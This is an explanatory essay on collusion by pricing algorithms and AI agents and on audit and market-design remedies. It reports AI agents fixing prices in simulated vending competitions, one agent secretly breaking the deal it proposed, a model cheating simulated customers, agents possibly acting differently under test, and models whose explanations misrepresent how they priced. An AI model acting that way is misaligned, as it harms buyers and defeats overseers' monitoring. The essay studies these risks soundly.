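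In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran competing simulated vending machines. According to TechFeed, the agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street.

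All three sellers were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. After the other two agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, which could win customers from both until they responded.

GPT-5.6 Sol won the round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5's $11,182 came from the solo test, according to TechFeed, though some reports mistakenly credit the model with winning this round.

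The legal position is simpler here than in the pricing experiments, where the agents never communicated. Real firms that agreed on a minimum price by email would be fixing prices, and a firm that secretly undercut the others would still have made the agreement.

Separate agents can also leave a group worse off without forming a cartel. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and co-authors, November 2026) studied four simulated settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This finding isn't a reason for competing sellers to share an agent, because a shared agent could maximise their joint profit at their customers' expense.

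### How much can simulations tell us?

The agents in Vending-Bench knew they were in a simulation, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. A model that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones better, just as a person who lies in a board game may be honest at work. The instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages ruthless behaviour. A normal business would probably ask for profit within the law, and the GPT-4 experiment showed how much a change of wording can matter.

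These are good reasons not to treat nine cartels in 12 runs as a forecast for real companies. But Retail Systems also reports that Andon Labs' co-founder thinks models may not distinguish simulation from reality as reliably as people do. An owner therefore can't count on a model behaving well just because the money is real.

The objection has less force against the pricing experiments, where the agents received an ordinary instruction to make money and had no chance to lie to anyone. The more serious problem there is that the market was unrealistic. Demand never changed, no new sellers arrived, and nobody stepped in when prices reached 3.00 and profits collapsed. A real owner might notice such a collapse fairly quickly, but would be less likely to correct a price near the monopoly level, because profits would be high.

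Many of the models were also small or old. Lee chose each company's cheapest model and turned its reasoning down as far as possible, and most of the results from Keppo and colleagues come from a small model they could run themselves. The GPT-5.2 tests suggest that high prices don't depend on weak reasoning. Bichler and colleagues also found high prices with GPT-5.6 Terra, with and without reasoning, but only in single runs. Stronger models are now available, and they could set higher or lower prices.

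Field evidence is still scarce because, as Keppo and colleagues note, firms began using language models for pricing too recently to have produced much public data. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents chose the products, suppliers and prices, and took customers' requests over Slack. This shows that agents can already hold this much authority in a real business, but seven office vending machines can't show how agents would behave in a market where their competitors use agents too.

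## Auditing algorithms and changing market rules

Antitrust law usually requires an agreement, so it does little about pricing agents that reach high prices independently. Researchers have proposed that marketplaces change which products buyers see, or that regulators examine sellers' records or test their software.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

A marketplace already sees every seller's price and decides which products to display, so it can reward price cuts without knowing anything about the sellers' software. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two ways of doing this. Under the simpler rule, the marketplace shows buyers only the cheapest products. In theory, if sellers compete, prices fall to cost and buyers gain even if the marketplace hides up to 63% of the products.

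Patient sellers can defeat this rule. Suppose the platform displays only one of two sellers, and the displayed seller earns $100 a round at the monopoly price. If both charge that price, each is displayed half the time and averages $50 a round. A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost $100 once, but nothing afterwards if its rival responds by pricing at cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price high is worth $50/0.05 = $1,000, about ten times as much as undercutting. Buyers still pay the monopoly price, and they have less choice.

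The second rule, dynamic steering, lets the seller that cuts its price keep the slot in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed cushion. If rivals won't sell below cost, a cushion of $3 lets the seller keep the slot indefinitely at $3 above cost. If it earns more than $50 a round at that price, undercutting is more profitable than colluding, however patient the seller is.

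Johnson and his co-authors tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers with a discount factor of 0.95. They measured consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. This surplus falls when prices rise and also when buyers have fewer products to choose from.

| | Fairly different products | Close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Price without steering | 1.68 | 1.74 |
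| Consumer surplus, simple steering of all buyers | −7% | +35% |
| Consumer surplus, best result with dynamic steering | +25% | +75% |

These figures come from one combination of learning settings. The researchers also tried 10,000 combinations with 70% of buyers steered. In the market with fairly different products, simple steering helped buyers in 13% of the combinations and dynamic steering in 68%. With close substitutes, both helped buyers in about 80% of the combinations.

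Dynamic steering can also let prices rise again if the platform steers every buyer. This happened in the simulations, probably because a seller without the slot sold nothing over a wide range of prices and so couldn't learn that a lower price would help. The platform may not want to use the rule either, because revenue per buyer fell in these simulations. A platform that takes a percentage of sales would earn less unless lower prices attracted enough additional shoppers. To make up the difference, each 1% gain in consumer surplus would have to bring in about 2% more shoppers when products are fairly different, compared with 0.3% when they are close substitutes.

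### Protecting a price cut with advance orders

Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, points out that dynamic steering works poorly when sellers have different costs. The seller with lower costs would often win the slot without special effort to compete, and it might be unable to supply most of the market.

Banerjee's alternative is an order book, in which buyers commit some of their future purchases at a price well below the recent one. Any seller willing to charge that price can take the whole block of orders. Suppose petrol stations have been charging 1.80, their cost is 1, and buyers commit half of their demand for five rounds at 1.56. Without the committed orders, a station that undercut its rivals might earn only 0.20 per round in the price war that follows. With them, half of its sales keep a margin of 0.56, so it earns 0.5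 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.38 per round, and the punishment for undercutting is weaker.

Banerjee simulated this with two deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network. Without the order book, the average price was 1.65, against a competitive price of 1.47. When new sellers learned in a market with the order book, the average was 1.56, which closed 47% of the gap. With unequal costs, the order book closed 36% of the gap. An order book was ever active in only 10 of the 100 final runs, so most of the effect came from what the sellers had learned during training.

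The mechanism works without access to anyone's algorithm, but it needs a lot of committed buyers. It worked best when they committed 40–50% of demand for several rounds, and small commitments did little. A seller may also refuse a fixed price if its own costs could rise. Banerjee suggests tying the price to a public index, such as the wholesale price of petrol.

### Checking a seller's records for regret

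A regulator could instead check whether a seller's past prices are consistent with competition. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test based on swap regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing one of its prices with another. A competitive seller doesn't have much swap regret because it already charges roughly the most profitable price given its rivals' prices.

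In the opening example with no costs, suppose a seller usually charges 5 but occasionally tries 3.75 at random, while its rival stays at 5. According to its records, the seller sold 5 units and earned 25 in each round at the higher price, and sold 7.5 units and earned 28.1 in each round at the lower one. It could have earned 3.1 more in every round when it charged 5, so it fails the audit. If both sellers charge 3.33, neither could have earned more by charging a different price, so both pass.

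The auditor needs the seller's prices and sales, and the probability with which its software chose each price, but not the code or the rival's records. Without random price trials, the seller's records can't show how much it would have sold at another price. The trials could also show a seller that it has misread demand.

The original test requires a seller to try every allowed price with some probability. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, relax this requirement. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did try. This is the most it could have sold, so a seller can't pass the test by hiding information.

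The test may need a huge amount of data. Suppose a seller tries each of ten allowed prices at least 1% of the time, and an auditor wants 95% confidence in separating sellers whose regret is below 5% of the highest price from those whose regret is above 10%. The researchers' formula guarantees that confidence only after about 6.8 billion rounds. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the researchers acknowledge that the test is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

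### Honest failures and false passes

A seller can fail the regret test without colluding. If one seller in the example charges 2 while its rival charges 3.33, it earns 18.7, but it could have earned 22.2 by matching its rival. It therefore has high regret, even though its customers pay a low price. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are readily available and that a firm has no sensible business reason to use a bad one. That is reasonable for a large retailer, but a small shop with a basic repricer might fail the test because it chose a bad pricing rule.

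Sellers with high prices can also pass, because the auditor usually doesn't know their exact costs. In the example, competing sellers with costs of 2.50 would also charge 5, so a seller with no costs would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 2.50 plausible. The 2025 paper shows that this can happen with Q-learning sellers that know their true costs. One seller had a cost of 0.10, and its regret was about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. When the auditor allowed for costs of up to 0.30, its estimated regret fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. One remedy would be to make pricing software record the costs its users enter.

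The regulator also needs to test both sellers' algorithms. The random pricer that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied can keep prices high even against a rival with no swap regret. The rival would pass the test, but the random pricer would fail because it could have earned more by undercutting. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends requiring low swap regret from sellers' algorithms generally, which would leave firms free to choose how to achieve it.

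### Testing the algorithm itself

Joseph Harrington has suggested banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, and checking for them by reading the code or running the software on simulated inputs. Punishment of price cuts is an obvious property to look for. A test for it could follow Calvano and colleagues' experiment, in which they forced one seller to cut its price and watched how the other responded.

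Hartline and colleagues object that an auditor can learn little about how a neural network behaves from reading its code, and that no test can cover every market condition. A firm could also design its software to behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

Testing one firm's algorithm against a standard rival might also miss collusion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) confirmed in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that trained Q-learners mostly stop colluding when they are paired with new rivals, so a regulator would need to test the actual competitors' algorithms together.

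Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose that an auditor query each seller's software for the price it would charge after every possible pair of prices. The auditor can then draw an arrow from each pair to the one that would follow. With three allowed prices, there are nine pairs. In a simple competitive market, all nine lead straight to the competitive price. In one collusive market, seven lead first to a price war and then back to the high price. A bottleneck like this suggests punishment, and the auditor can spot the bottleneck without knowing the sellers' costs or what their customers would pay.

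Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 allowed prices, the size of the largest bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with the profit gain. The measure can help decide which sellers to investigate, but it doesn't prove collusion, and the researchers don't offer a cut-off. It misses grim triggers, though the Q-learners almost never learned these. It also requires software that has stopped learning and doesn't choose prices at random. Two sellers with 15 prices can face 225 situations if the software remembers one round, but over 11 million if it remembers three.

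Banerjee makes the problem more manageable by designing software that is easier to interpret. The software distinguishes only 375 situations, based on both sellers' price levels and on the direction and persistence of the rival's recent price changes. It chooses among six moves, such as matching the rival's price or slightly undercutting it. When a rival lowered its price by two steps for five rounds, the software cut its own price by an average of 0.06, and when the rival raised its price by the same amount, the software raised its own by 0.10.

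When the seller was then forced to cut its price without the order book, its total discounted profit fell by 0.25, so the response was strong enough to deter undercutting. With the order book, the same cut raised the seller's profit by 0.57. This is good evidence about why the remedy worked in the simulation, but a regulator couldn't expect real firms to use software this easy to read without requiring it.

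All of these tests look for punishment, so they could miss sellers that keep prices high by mistake. A regret test could catch those sellers.

### Remedies for language-model sellers

A language model can respond to a long history of prices and to its own notes, so an auditor can't list every situation it might face. The remedies tested so far mostly change the model's instructions or incentives. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a September 2026 study by Abdullah Garra, compares three such remedies. The sellers were pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents given the prompt that had produced the higher prices with GPT-4. On the price scale below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

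| Remedy | Average price | Price level | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty reduced the profits that the agents saw, and it grew the longer and further prices stayed above the competitive level. The agents didn't know the formula, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a penalty. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly in the simulation, but a real regulator would have to estimate it from costs and demand, the same difficulty that weakens the regret test.

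The third seller charged random prices centred on the old competitive price of 1.47. Adding it lowered the competitive price to 1.38, and the two agents charged even less than that. But in a real market, someone would have to run a business that set its prices this way, possibly at a loss. The results are suggestive at best, since they come from only one model and seven runs per condition.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tests of a smaller DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. When given an ordinary instruction to maximise profit, the model charged an average of 1.67. Telling it that its behaviour and thoughts would be monitored lowered the price to 1.57. But when the instruction also told it to avoid collusion, the price rose to 1.90, and adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised it to 2.07. The profit gain fell from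 0.44 to almost zero, so this prompt hurt buyers without helping sellers. GPT-5-mini had priced almost at cost when told not to collude, so the effect of such a prompt is hard to predict.

Reading an agent's reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either. Lee and Park (2026, *Faithful yet Collusive*) compared nine language models' explanations of their pricing with how they actually set prices. The most collusive model's explanations openly stated an intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it reached its prices. The model with the most accurate explanations still set prices above the competitive level.

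Under the certification paper's proposal, AI agents would need approval before making market decisions. The paper's experiments support the case against relying on prompts, but they don't test a certification scheme. Such a scheme would have to cover more than the model, because the wording of the prompt and the information an agent receives can change its prices substantially. A firm might need a new certificate whenever it changed either one. The agent might also behave differently if it recognised a certification test as a simulation.

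### Would restrictions lose the benefits of fast pricing?

Hartline and colleagues object to outright bans on pricing algorithms because software that reacts quickly can benefit customers, for example by cutting rents in a recession. They count San Francisco's 2024 rule on automated rent-setting as such a ban.

Most of these remedies still let software respond to the market. Under a regret test, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, because higher demand makes a higher price the best choice for each hotel. The order book doesn't restrict what sellers charge other buyers. Dynamic steering is harder to defend on this point, because a seller can lose its advantage by raising its price even if its costs have gone up.

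The regret test can also wrongly fail a firm that competes against fast pricing software. In the earlier example, the software always charges 0.5 less than its rival, and the rival responds by charging 4.75 and earns 22.6. If the software takes a round to react, the auditor will see that the rival could have earned 25.4 in a single round by charging 3.56 while the software stayed at 4.25. The rival therefore fails the test, although it has no collusive software and is making the best of its position.

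Hartline and colleagues accept this kind of result because they regard a seller as collusive if it keeps its price high in anticipation of its rivals' reactions. But a law based on the regret test would come close to requiring firms to ignore how competitors will respond, and US courts have been reluctant to require that.
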